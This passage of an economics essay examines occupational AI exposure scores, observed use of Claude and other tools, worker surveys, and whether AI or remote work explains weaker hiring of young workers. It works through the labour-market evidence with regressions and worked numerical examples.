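Defenders of the scores can reply that the overlap with remote work reflects how people use AI, since much chatbot use is for desk work. In Anthropic's data, programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers are among the most exposed workers, while the tasks of cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders appear too rarely to count. Ranking bartenders above programmers would reduce the overlap, but the score would then describe how people use Claude less accurately.

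Remote work may also have made office work easier to hand to AI, as *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues. People working from home had to put instructions in writing, keep files online and hand over work in pieces that a colleague elsewhere could pick up, and software can pick up such pieces too.

*Organizational Technology Ladders*, which argues that remote work led companies to hire for AI skills, includes its own placebo test. If companies that went remote had already been keener on technology, their remote work in 2021 and 2022 should also be correlated with growth in their hiring for AI skills from 2017 to 2019. The test found no such correlation, either across companies or across occupations within them. The estimate across companies was almost exactly zero, but the one across occupations was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable correlation.

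I find this reply convincing as a defence of how the scores rank office jobs against manual jobs. But the AI-free index shows that this ranking requires no special knowledge of AI. To be useful, an AI score should improve on a plain measure of desk work, and the natural test is whether it better predicts who uses AI.

Ogut and Yin compared their combined score with a 2024 survey of AI use at work and found a rank correlation of 0.28 across 333 occupations. They consider this moderate result unsurprising, since people don't adopt every tool that could help them. Comparing AI use with their AI-free ranking would be more informative. If AI use depended only on desk work, its correlation with the AI-free ranking should be roughly 0.28 ÷ 0.87, or 0.32. If it depended only on what the AI score measures, the correlation should be roughly 0.28 × 0.87, or 0.24. These values are so close that data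 on 333 occupations would be barely enough to distinguish them.

Occupations where the scores part ways are more informative than the average occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several:

| | Higher AI exposure | Lower AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Teleworkable | Most such occupations | Family therapists, lawyers, sales managers |
| Not teleworkable | Bank tellers, file clerks, receptionists | Most such occupations |

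If remote work explains a change in employment, the change should show up among therapists and lawyers but not among tellers and receptionists, and if AI explains it, the reverse should be true. Few occupations allow this comparison. Only two that can be done remotely are in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI.

These cases can separate AI from remote work but not from desk work in general, because tellers and file clerks still do a kind of desk work. That would require comparing desk jobs with one another, such as file clerks with sales managers. The ratings are least reliable for such comparisons, as the differences between Claude's and Gemini's ratings of managers showed.

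Timing could help distinguish the effects of AI from a general trend in desk work, because AI has not improved at every kind of desk work at once. If AI is responsible for a change, translators, illustrators and programmers should each be affected soon after the tools for their own work become good enough, whereas a general trend would affect them all at the same time. AIOE is poorly suited to this test because nearly all of the AI applications it covers produce the same ranking of occupations.

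The cleanest evidence would come from comparing people in the same occupation. An employer could give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its offices, then compare hiring and output between the two halves after a year. Everyone would have a desk job and both halves would have the same rules on working from home, so neither desk work nor remote work rules could explain a difference in results. Repeating the trial in thirty or forty occupations would also test the scores. If they measure exposure to AI, the occupations with the highest scores should show the largest changes.

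## Measures of observed AI use and what they say about unemployment

In 2020, economists could check the teleworkability index by counting who worked from home. The equivalent check for AI exposure measures is to count who uses AI at work and for which tasks. These counts come from either AI companies' usage records or surveys of workers. The two sources give different results for some of the occupations people worry about most.

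### From feasible tasks to observed use

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a measure based on company records, which they call "observed exposure". They start with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for a language model, with or without added software. A feasible task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, in records from August and November 2025. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which Claude assists a person gets half. The score of an occupation is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. In simplified form,

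$$O_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\, f_{k,i}\, u_{k,i}\, w_{k,i}$$

where π is the task's share of working time, *f* is 1 if the task is feasible, *u* is 1 if Claude's records show enough use, and *w* is 1 for automated use and 0.5 for assistance. An invented insurance clerk shows how the steps combine:

| Task | Share of time | Feasible | Enough use | Kind of use | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
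| Answering routine questions | 40% | Yes | Yes | Automated | 0.40 |
| Checking documents | 30% | Yes | Yes | Assistance | 0.15 |
| Updating an old records system | 20% | Yes | No | – | 0 |
| Visiting damaged homes | 10% | No | – | – | 0 |

The clerk scores 0.55, although a language model could speed up 90 percent of the work.

The gap is often wider in real occupations. For computer and mathematical jobs, Massenkoff and McCrory put the feasible share of tasks at 94 percent and the covered share at 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. Authorising drug refills, which a language model could plausibly speed up, is one feasible task missing from Claude's records. Laws, special software or the need for a person to check the result can all keep feasible tasks out of the records.

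Part of the gap between 94 and 33 percent comes from how coverage is measured rather than from unused potential. If people used Claude for every feasible computing task, but only as an assistant, coverage would be 47 percent because assistive use gets half weight. The records also exclude use of other companies' models.

The measure can exaggerate use in another respect, because it counts a task as covered once use of Claude for it passes a threshold, even if only a small minority of the people who do the task use Claude. Coverage of 75 percent for programmers doesn't mean that three-quarters of them use Claude, or that Claude does three-quarters of their work. The equivalent in 2020 would have been to count bookkeeping as remote work once enough bookkeepers worked from home, even if most still went to the office.

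Massenkoff and McCrory had to choose the threshold and the weights. Anthropic reports that other reasonable choices give almost the same ranking of jobs, but every version uses the same customers' records.

### Whose conversations?

Anthropic's customers are not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compare each occupation's share of a platform's conversations with its share of US jobs:

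$$\psi_k = \frac{\text{share of conversations}}{\text{share of employment}}$$

Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, a ratio of about 9. Their share of enterprise use is 52 percent. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations, a ratio of less than 0.1.

To test whether this matters for research on jobs, Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences regression with ten exposure scores built from Claude and Microsoft Copilot data, using 13.1 million yearly records of US workers from 2015 to 2024. With all ten scores, employment fell after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, but the largest estimated decline was 1.9 times the smallest. Changing only the date of the AI usage data made a large difference. The estimated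 relative decline for each standard deviation of exposure was 0.12 percentage points with Anthropic's earliest consumer data and 0.22 points with its latest.

They also rebuilt Anthropic's measure separately from consumer and enterprise records. The consumer version gave a statistically significant fall in employment, and the enterprise version gave a rise that was not significant. A factor of 1.9 is small compared with the factor of eleven that the same two economists found among six exposure measures of different kinds. Still, all ten scores are supposed to describe the same occupations, and a researcher who chooses one is also choosing which customers' AI use to measure.

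Yin and Ogut correct for this by dividing each occupation's score by ψ. For Anthropic's measure, the estimated fall in employment then shrinks by 93 percent, from 0.14 points to 0.01. For Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, it shrinks by 42 percent. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers also become the most exposed occupations, whereas statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed before the correction.

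This correction probably goes too far. It makes sense if cashiers rarely appear in Claude's records because they have no access to it at work. But if the reason is that a chatbot is of little use at a checkout, their low score was already right. The correction also favours large occupations. Applying it to raw conversation shares would just produce each occupation's share of employment. Yin and Ogut treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, and the true figure could lie well inside it.

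The choice of platform also affects a check that Anthropic offered in support of its measure. Occupations with 10 points more coverage had official growth projections for 2024 to 2034 that were 0.6 points lower, while the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues showed no such link. Agreement with the official projections would be modest support at best, since they add little to past trends. Yin and Ogut repeated the check with other sources, measuring the difference in projected growth for each standard deviation of the score:

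| Source of the score | Difference in projected growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot records | −1.50 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | −0.70 |
| Survey of AI use at work | +1.67 |
| ChatGPT records | +1.74 |

In the survey, the only one of the four sources that samples the whole workforce, the occupations that use AI most are those the government expects to grow faster.

### Asking the workers

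Economists who had surveyed Americans about remote work in 2020 later added questions about generative AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines four rounds of the survey from August 2025 to May 2026, each with about 5,000 adults. Respondents name their occupation and see its ten most important O*NET activities. They mark the activities they do, then those for which they regularly use generative AI. The survey includes people who never use AI, unlike company records.

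In May 2026, 45 percent of workers reported using generative AI for their jobs. The true figure is probably higher, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

Bick and colleagues then tested how well published exposure scores account for differences in use between occupations:

| Exposure score | Variation in use explained |
|---|---|
| AIOE | 53% |
| GPT-4's ratings, full credit for added software | 50% |
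| GPT-4's ratings, half credit | 40% |
| Webb's patent-based index | 23% |
| GPT-4's ratings, no credit | 5% |

The best of these correspond to correlations of about 0.7, much higher than the 0.28 that Ogut and Yin found with survey data from 2024. AI use has spread since then, and Bick and colleagues give more weight to large occupations, where the survey is more precise. This evidence suggests that the better scores predict who uses AI.

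The indices may do so only because they identify desk work. AIOE, which performs best, is also the index that a simple measure of manual ability can largely reproduce. Bick and colleagues did not include such a measure in their comparison. Until someone does, the 53 percent can't be attributed to AIOE's information about AI.

The largest errors are more informative than the averages. The next table compares the share of workers who use generative AI with the share predicted from GPT-4's ratings. The predictions give full credit to tasks where AI would need added software to help.

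| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers use AI far less than one would expect from their tasks. Bick and colleagues cite fixed procedures, rules about confidential data, weaker computer skills and little incentive to experiment as reasons. Chief executives and security analysts have more freedom to decide how they work. The figure for construction equipment operators is less reliable, because the survey includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. In a random sample of that size, a share near 60 percent has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

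Customer service and data entry are also where the survey conflicts most clearly with observed exposure. They rank second and third on Anthropic's measure, yet fewer than a third of the people in these jobs say they use generative AI. Some of the conflict may come from misclassified conversations. The software that assigns a chat to an O*NET task usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it tends to assign generic tasks. It labelled more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that have this task. In Bick and colleagues' comparison, the survey and the records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all have correlations below 0.4 with one another.

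But both sources could also be right. A company can connect Claude to its own systems and have it answer customers directly. Anthropic records that as automated use, while a customer service representative at the same company may truthfully report never using AI. For forecasting job losses, the company's use is arguably more important than the representative's. A survey of workers misses both that use and the people AI has already replaced.

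AI use varies in degree, whereas in 2020 a worker either commuted or didn't. Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only about one in six occupations and for no single task. A programmer who uses AI for one task out of five counts as a user in the occupation figures.

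Workers in the same occupation also differ in whether they use AI. Occupation explains less than 18 percent of the variation between individuals, and the best exposure scores explain about half of that. The task explains about 11 percent of the variation in whether a person uses AI for it, while the task and the person together explain 44 percent. Remote work showed a similar pattern, with the employer mattering more than the occupation.

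Some of these personal habits seem to come from experience. Workers who had already used generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. The average worker does 4.7 of the listed tasks. Part of the difference must exist because keen people start earlier. If the rest comes from learning, workers will use AI for more tasks even in occupations where the share of users has stopped rising.

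### When a feasible task stays with a person

An employer can have good reasons to leave a feasible task with a person. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, explain adoption by comparative advantage, using a survey of German employees linked to information about their workplaces. Exposure scores describe how well AI does a task. The employer also cares about what AI costs to use, how well the present worker does the task and what that worker earns. Roughly, AI takes over when

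$$\frac{\text{AI's productivity}}{\text{cost of using AI}} > \frac{\text{worker's productivity}}{\text{wage}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can process 12 forms an hour for $40, including the cost of the time someone spends checking them. That is 0.30 forms per dollar. A clerk who processes 6 forms an hour for $30 completes 0.20 forms per dollar, so AI is cheaper. Another clerk with the same exposure score processes 9 forms an hour for $25, or 0.36 forms per dollar, and keeps the task.

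Lindenlaub and colleagues' index accounts for almost 60 percent of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14 percent for a model based on exposure alone. The two approaches differ substantially for about 30 percent of workers. The comparison slightly favors the index, because Lindenlaub and colleagues infer the cost of using AI for each task from how much people already use it. Part of the better fit comes from using that data, as it did when Dey and colleagues revised the telework rules after seeing who had worked from home. A fairer test would estimate the costs from one year's data and use them to predict the next year's adoption.

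The 14 percent is also much lower than the 40 to 53 percent for the better scores in the American survey. The two figures may not conflict, because the German survey dates from 2024, when fewer people used AI, and covers a different labour market.

Even so, the inequality explains how AI use can spread quickly while the tasks stay the same, which exposure scores can't explain. If the cost of using AI to process forms falls from $40 to $30, AI processes 0.40 forms per dollar, more than either clerk. Bick and co-authors used a model with a similar logic for remote work.

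### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Unemployed people in the government's household survey report their previous job, so economists can compare unemployment between more and less exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen very slightly in the exposed group relative to the unexposed group, but they could not distinguish the change from zero. They tried other cut-offs for the exposed group, from the top half of workers to the top 5 percent. They also used unemployment insurance claims instead of survey answers, and again found no clear effect.

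The comparison can detect only fairly large changes. Anthropic estimates that it would detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. One point in the most exposed quarter of workers is about one worker in 400 overall, so job losses that matter to many families could go undetected. A white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession, which doubled US unemployment, would raise the exposed group's rate from 3 to 6 percent, and the comparison should detect that easily. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs were laid off, the exposed group's rate would reach 43 percent, which would be obvious without a regression.

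Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) had earlier run a broader set of tests in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. They divided occupations into five groups by AIOE score. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 in the least exposed. The unemployment rate does not capture displaced workers who stop looking for work or move to safer occupations, so they also examined both outcomes. Exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force, and they were moving to less exposed occupations less often than in 2018.

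Repeating the analysis with four other exposure measures gave broadly similar results. With two of them, unemployment rose slightly among the most exposed workers relative to everyone else, by about 0.2 points using GPT-4's ratings and 0.3 points using a similar measure based on GPT-3.5. Both rises are well below what Anthropic's test could detect. Language models produced both sets of ratings, so the two results may share an error and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

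The large gap between 0.94 and 0.30 points doesn't rule out that AI raised unemployment among the most exposed workers. In an ordinary slowdown, unemployment usually rises faster among construction labourers, who are less exposed to AI, than among accountants, who are more exposed. Suppose a slowdown alone would have added 0.9 points for the least exposed workers and 0.1 for the most exposed. An actual rise of 0.3 points among the most exposed would then include 0.2 points that the slowdown doesn't explain. Because of the pandemic, studies that start in 2020 have the opposite bias and tend to overstate AI's effect on unemployment.

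Newer data have not settled the matter. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, extended Eckhardt and Goldschlag's series into 2026 and saw a broad weakening of the labour market rather than job losses driven by AI. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported no upward trend in the share of unemployed people who came from more exposed occupations. McCrory updated Anthropic's comparison in July 2026 and again found no worsening for exposed workers relative to others, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

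The main contrary result comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board. The paper combines GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI with AI adoption in each industry, measured by the share of job advertisements that mention AI or machine learning skills. About 24 percent of the labour force is above average on both, including software developers, lawyers and bank managers. These workers' unemployment rate is still lower than that of people in jobs with low exposure and adoption, but it has risen more than that of other groups since language models arrived.

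The rise comes from exposed workers taking longer to find a new job once they are out of work. They lose their jobs about as often as before, relative to other workers. Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points. The natural rate is the level that persists when the economy is neither overheating nor in a slump.

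These results conflict less than they appear to. If the 24 percent of workers in the exposed group accounted for the whole 0.2 points, their own unemployment would be about 0.8 points higher, just under the smallest rise that Anthropic's test could detect. Ahn and Carollo's method also has the advantage of testing for effects where AI is feasible and employers are adopting it. A hospital nurse and a software developer can both have above-average exposure, but only the developer works in an industry where employers advertise for many AI skills.

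The method's results are also more open to other explanations. Software and finance companies advertise for AI skills, and many of them also hired heavily and went remote in the pandemic. Ahn and Carollo control for lasting differences between industries and for the general state of the labour market when they estimate AI's effect on job finding. Those controls can't remove the effect of some other shock that hit exposed workers in these industries after 2022. A Brookings review lists over-hiring in the pandemic and suitability for remote work among the rival explanations for such findings.

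### When the absence of unemployment would count

Suppose a high exposure score really did mean that many jobs would eventually go. Whether anyone should have seen a rise in unemployment by now depends on several steps between a feasible task and a person out of work. A rough estimate of the rise is

$$\Delta U = E \times A \times S \times C \times J$$

*E* is the extra share of work that AI could do in exposed jobs, compared with other jobs. *A* is the share of that work for which people actually use AI, and *S* is the share of time it saves when they use it. *C* is the fraction of the saved time that employers turn into job cuts instead of more output. *J* is the fraction of the people affected who are unemployed at the time of the survey, which is below one because many will have found other work or retired.

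These values are invented but moderate: *E* is 0.5, *S* is 0.5, *C* is one-third and *J* is 0.2. If *A* is 0.3, exposed occupations lose 2.5 percent of their jobs and their unemployment rate rises by 0.5 points, which Anthropic's comparison would miss. If *A* is 0.6, the rise is 1 point, the smallest the comparison can detect, and if *A* is 0.9, it is 1.5 points. With adoption as shallow as Bick and colleagues found, there would probably be no visible rise whether or not the scores identify the jobs that will eventually disappear, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against the scores.

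In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so unemployment did not rise that far within one year, the shortest period he gave. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Both forecasts give a time frame, which Frey and Osborne's probabilities do not.

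The absence of a rise in unemployment among exposed workers, relative to other groups, would become strong evidence if most of them used AI for most of their feasible tasks and employers had had a few years to adjust. The comparison would also need to allow for ordinary slowdowns, which hit manual workers harder. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise among new graduates, but suggests that 2026 may be the first year in which workplace use is wide enough for effects to be detectable.

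Economists can already look for effects in the occupations where they should appear first, such as programming and security analysis, where about 80 percent of workers use generative AI. A few companies have adopted AI more deeply. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents in interactive use there worked six times as many hours as employees by August 2026. Output per person rose, and junior technical posts made up a smaller share of the company's openings. But employees' attention became the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's experience suggests that deep adoption can change whom an employer hires before it causes layoffs, though a fast-growing AI company is a poor model for an insurer or a city government.

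Even strong evidence of this kind would count against the ratings only as forecasts of displacement. The ratings could still be right about feasibility if *C* were close to zero, as radiology suggests it can be. Researchers could discredit the ratings as measures of feasibility only by finding tasks that workers don't speed up with AI even when they have the tools, permission and a good reason to try.

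The timing also depends on how much the tasks in a job depend on one another. In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, workers can benefit from partial automation until machines take over the last tasks that need a person. If many jobs work this way, *C* would stay low as adoption rose and then increase abruptly, so several years of high adoption without a rise in unemployment would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. McCrory points out that O*NET has no occupation in which Claude yet handles every task.

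## Remote work or AI: two explanations for weaker hiring of young workers

An occupation's unemployment rate leaves out people its employers never hired. Payroll records capture that lost hiring better, and the most widely discussed sign that AI may be reducing employment comes from the records of workers aged 22 to 25.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 89 young workers for every 100 they started with, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have if they had grown as fast as the others. In data up to July 2025, the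 shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The shortfall comes from weaker hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did not start leaving or losing their jobs more often than those in the least exposed ones.

In ADP's data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and not clearly different from zero. The size of the gap in ADP's data may be peculiar to its clients, which tend to be larger than the average employer. But the two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, above 20 points in both. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because of changes in how the Census Bureau weights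 its survey. Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the large gap in white-collar industries.

### How a missing cause inflates an estimate

Suppose that remote work reduces the junior share of new hires by 4 percentage points wherever it is common, and that AI has no effect. The figures below are invented.

| Occupation | Share of all hires | AI exposure | Remote work | Change in junior share |
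|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 40% | High | Common | −4 |
| Receptionists | 10% | High | Rare | 0 |
| Lawyers | 10% | Low | Common | −4 |
| Roofers | 40% | Low | Rare | 0 |

A researcher who has only the AI scores will compare developers and receptionists, whose junior share fell by an average of 3.2 points, with lawyers and roofers, whose junior share fell by an average of 0.8. AI then seems to have reduced the junior share by 2.4 points. If the researcher also has data on remote work, they can compare developers with lawyers and receptionists with roofers, and both comparisons correctly give an effect of zero.

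Economists call this omitted-variable bias. When both exposures are measured on the same scale, the estimate from a regression that includes only AI is

$$\tilde{\beta}_{AI} = \beta_{AI} + \rho\,\beta_{R}$$

where β<sub>AI</sub> and β<sub>R</sub> are the true effects of AI and remote work and ρ is the correlation between the two exposures. In the example ρ is 0.6, so the formula gives 0 + 0.6 × (−4), or −2.4.

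The bias works equally in the other direction. If AI were the only cause of the weaker hiring, a researcher who left it out would blame remote work. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by using data on receptionists and lawyers, who make up a fifth of hires in the example, so an unrelated event at law firms would change the result.

### Hiring in four countries

Lambert and Schindler put exposure to remote work and exposure to AI into the same regression. They used 243 million records of new hires from online professional profiles and 407 million job advertisements. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Their data provider sorts jobs into seven levels of seniority by job title and the worker's career so far, and they count the bottom two as junior. About two-thirds of new hires were junior in 2019. By 2025 the share had fallen by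 roughly 8 to 11 percentage points in all four countries.

They measured AI exposure with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and remote work with the share of job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022. The two measures rank occupations in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.77, so the formula above implies that an estimate using only one of them is likely to be misleading. The table gives the change in percentage points between 2017–19 and 2023–25 for each standard deviation of exposure.

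| Outcome | Remote work alone | Remote work, AI held constant | AI alone | AI, remote work held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Advertisements asking for three years' experience or less, by state and occupation | −1.04 | −1.12 | −0.63 | +0.11 |
| The same advertisements, by firm | −1.29 | −1.17 | −1.03 | −0.15 |

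Each exposure seems to explain the decline when the regression includes only that one. When the regression includes both, the remote-work estimates hardly change, and none of the AI estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The two exposures have a correlation of about 0.67 after the regression removes differences between states and months. For the first row, the formula therefore predicts an estimate for AI alone of −0.41 + 0.67 × (−1.42) = −1.36, very near the actual estimate of −1.34.

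The result holds when Lambert and Schindler leave out any one major group of occupations, including computing, where the big technology layoffs began in late 2022. The AI estimate is insignificant even when they replace the remote-work score with a crude yes-or-no measure of whether an occupation is above the median.

The AI estimate of −0.41 is statistically insignificant, but its margin of error runs from about −1.1 to +0.3, so AI could still account for a good part of the decline in junior hiring. It is also uncertain whether remote work matters more than AI. The two estimates in the first row are about 1 point apart, but because the exposures overlap so much, the standard error of that difference is roughly calculated at nearly 0.7. The evidence from job advertisements is clearer, because the difference there is well outside the margin of error.

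The results for new hires also depend on which AI score is used. With a version of Felten and colleagues' index for language models, AI and remote work were both significant, and AI's estimate was slightly larger in size (−1.14 against −0.90). With Anthropic's data on the use of Claude, AI's estimate was slightly positive and remote work's was −1.83. For job advertisements, only remote work was significant, whichever of the three AI scores was used.

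### Why remote work might put employers off juniors

Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that juniors need supervision and learn from the people around them, and that both are harder at a distance. They treat hiring a junior as an investment. In a simplified form of their model, a senior worker is worth V<sub>S</sub> to the employer and a junior is worth V<sub>J</sub>:

$$V_S = \frac{s}{r+\delta_S} \qquad V_J = \frac{j + \lambda V_S}{r+\lambda+\delta_J}$$

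Here *s* and *j* are what the employer gains each year from a senior and a junior after paying them, with the cost of the time seniors spend supervising also deducted from *j*. Juniors become seniors at the rate λ, the two δs are the rates at which workers leave, and *r* is the employer's discount rate. If juniors and seniors are equally hard to recruit, the junior share of hires is V<sub>J</sub> / (V<sub>J</sub> + V<sub>S</sub>).

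Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is $15,000, *j* is $5,000, λ is 25 percent and the discount rate is 5 percent. Each year, 10 percent of seniors and 20 percent of juniors leave. A senior is then worth $100,000 and a junior $60,000, so juniors get 37.5 percent of the jobs. Now suppose the team goes remote, which adds $5,000 a year to the cost of supervising each junior and lowers λ to 15 percent. A junior is then worth $37,500, and the junior share of jobs falls to about 27 percent without any automation.

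Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found good evidence for the mechanism at one Fortune 500 firm, which they summarise in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026). Workers who sat beside their colleagues got more feedback than those even a short distance away, and younger workers lost the most when separated. But senior engineers wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring, according to economist David Deming's essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

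The company's hiring followed the same pattern. It hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, but it kept choosing experienced workers for teams spread over several locations. AI does not easily explain this difference, because both kinds of team had the same employer and presumably had access to much the same tools. However, the evidence comes from only one company, and feedback is unusually easy to count in software teams because their code reviews are written.

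Lambert and Schindler looked for the same effect across many employers. They compared firms that had advertised at least one remote job in 2021 or 2022 with firms that had not. They matched firms whose mix of occupations was similarly suited to remote work and similarly exposed to AI. By 2023–25, the junior share of hires had fallen by 1.28 percentage points more at the firms that offered remote work, or by 1.00 point more when both exposure scores were held constant. The share of advertisements open to people with three years' experience or less fell by about the same amount.

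This is their best evidence, since it compares employers that could have made the same choice, but it cannot fully separate the effects of remote work from those of AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* found that companies that went remote also went on to recruit more people with AI skills, so AI may have caused some of that extra point. Checking this would require knowing which of these firms adopted AI, and Lambert and Schindler had no measure of that on the same scale.

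A similar test for states and occupations was less convincing. The share of local advertisements offering remote work predicted a large fall in the junior share of hires, but the estimate shrank from −1.98 to −0.13 once the regression included the occupation's general remote-work score. Within the same occupation, differences between states in how much remote work employers offered added almost nothing to the prediction.

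### An uneven contest between two measures

The remote-work score measures what employers did, while the AI score measures what raters thought a language model could do. If adoption changes hiring, this difference favors the remote-work score, because the AI score is a noisier measure of adoption. When a regression includes two overlapping causes, the estimated effect of the better-measured one tends to include some of the other's effect.

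Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem. They created data in which AI alone caused the decline in the junior share, −1.83 points per standard deviation. They then added random noise to the AI score, which lowers its reliability (the share of its variation that reflects true exposure), and ran their regression 500 times at each level of noise.

| Reliability of the AI score | Typical estimate for remote work (truth: 0) | Typical estimate for AI (truth: −1.83) | Runs that wrongly blamed remote work |
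|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | −1.83 | 0% |
| 80% | −0.36 | −1.43 | 0% |
| 64% | −0.61 | −1.14 | 1.2% |
| 50% | −0.79 | −0.93 | 4.8% |

They conclude that the AI score would have to be implausibly noisy to produce their result. However, the last column uses a strict standard, counting a run only if remote work's estimate was significant and at least three times the size of AI's, and AI's was not significant. At 50 percent reliability, the estimates typically attribute nearly half of the effect to remote work, even though remote work caused none of it.

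It is also plausible that half of the score is noise. In Bick and colleagues' survey, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings explain only about half of the differences between occupations in generative AI use, even when tasks that need added software get full credit. Noise alone could produce something like the actual estimates of −1.42 for remote work and −0.41 for AI, but only if it made up about three-quarters of the score. At that level, a reliability of 25 percent, extending the simulation's arithmetic gives about −1.1 and −0.5.

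The noise may not be random, which would make the problem worse. Receptionists, who tend to work on site, use AI far less than their score predicts, while information security analysts, who can often work from home, use it more. If this holds generally, the remote-work score picks up differences in AI adoption that the AI score misses, and the regression will attribute AI's effect to remote work even more readily than in the simulation.

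Lambert and Schindler also ran a fairer comparison that measured both remote work and AI by feasibility, using Dingel and Neiman's teleworkability index for remote work. Remote work was still the stronger predictor in most comparisons. The exceptions included two comparisons of junior hiring within firms, where the AI estimate was larger. Unequal measurement therefore weakens their case for the remote-work explanation but doesn't eliminate it.

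### The reply from the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work scores to ADP's records. The next table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. The table includes only firms present in the data since 2018, so its figures differ a little from the 19 percent shortfall.

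| Held constant | Gap, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Teleworkability | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote advertisements together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

On these figures, remote work accounts for at most about 15 percent of the gap. Exposed occupations also fell behind less exposed ones among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk, where remote work is unlikely to be the cause.

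Education weakens the case for the AI explanation more than remote work does. Holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap is no longer statistically significant. The estimate in the last row is consistent with anything from a 19-point gap to a small gain for exposed occupations.

How much this matters depends on why education is related to the decline. Employers may have lost interest in recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because students learned less during the pandemic. In that case the smaller figure, which controls for degrees, is the better one. But formal education mostly teaches knowledge that people have written down, which language models are good at reproducing. If AI harms graduates because it can supply the same knowledge, controlling for degrees removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the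 two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right. They also find that among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed ones still shrank while the least exposed grew, so a problem with graduates can't fully explain the decline.

The same doubt applies to the remote-work explanation. Lambert and Schindler's main regressions include no occupational characteristics other than the two exposures, and graduates do much of the work that people can do from home. Weak demand for new graduates could therefore appear in their results as an effect of remote work.

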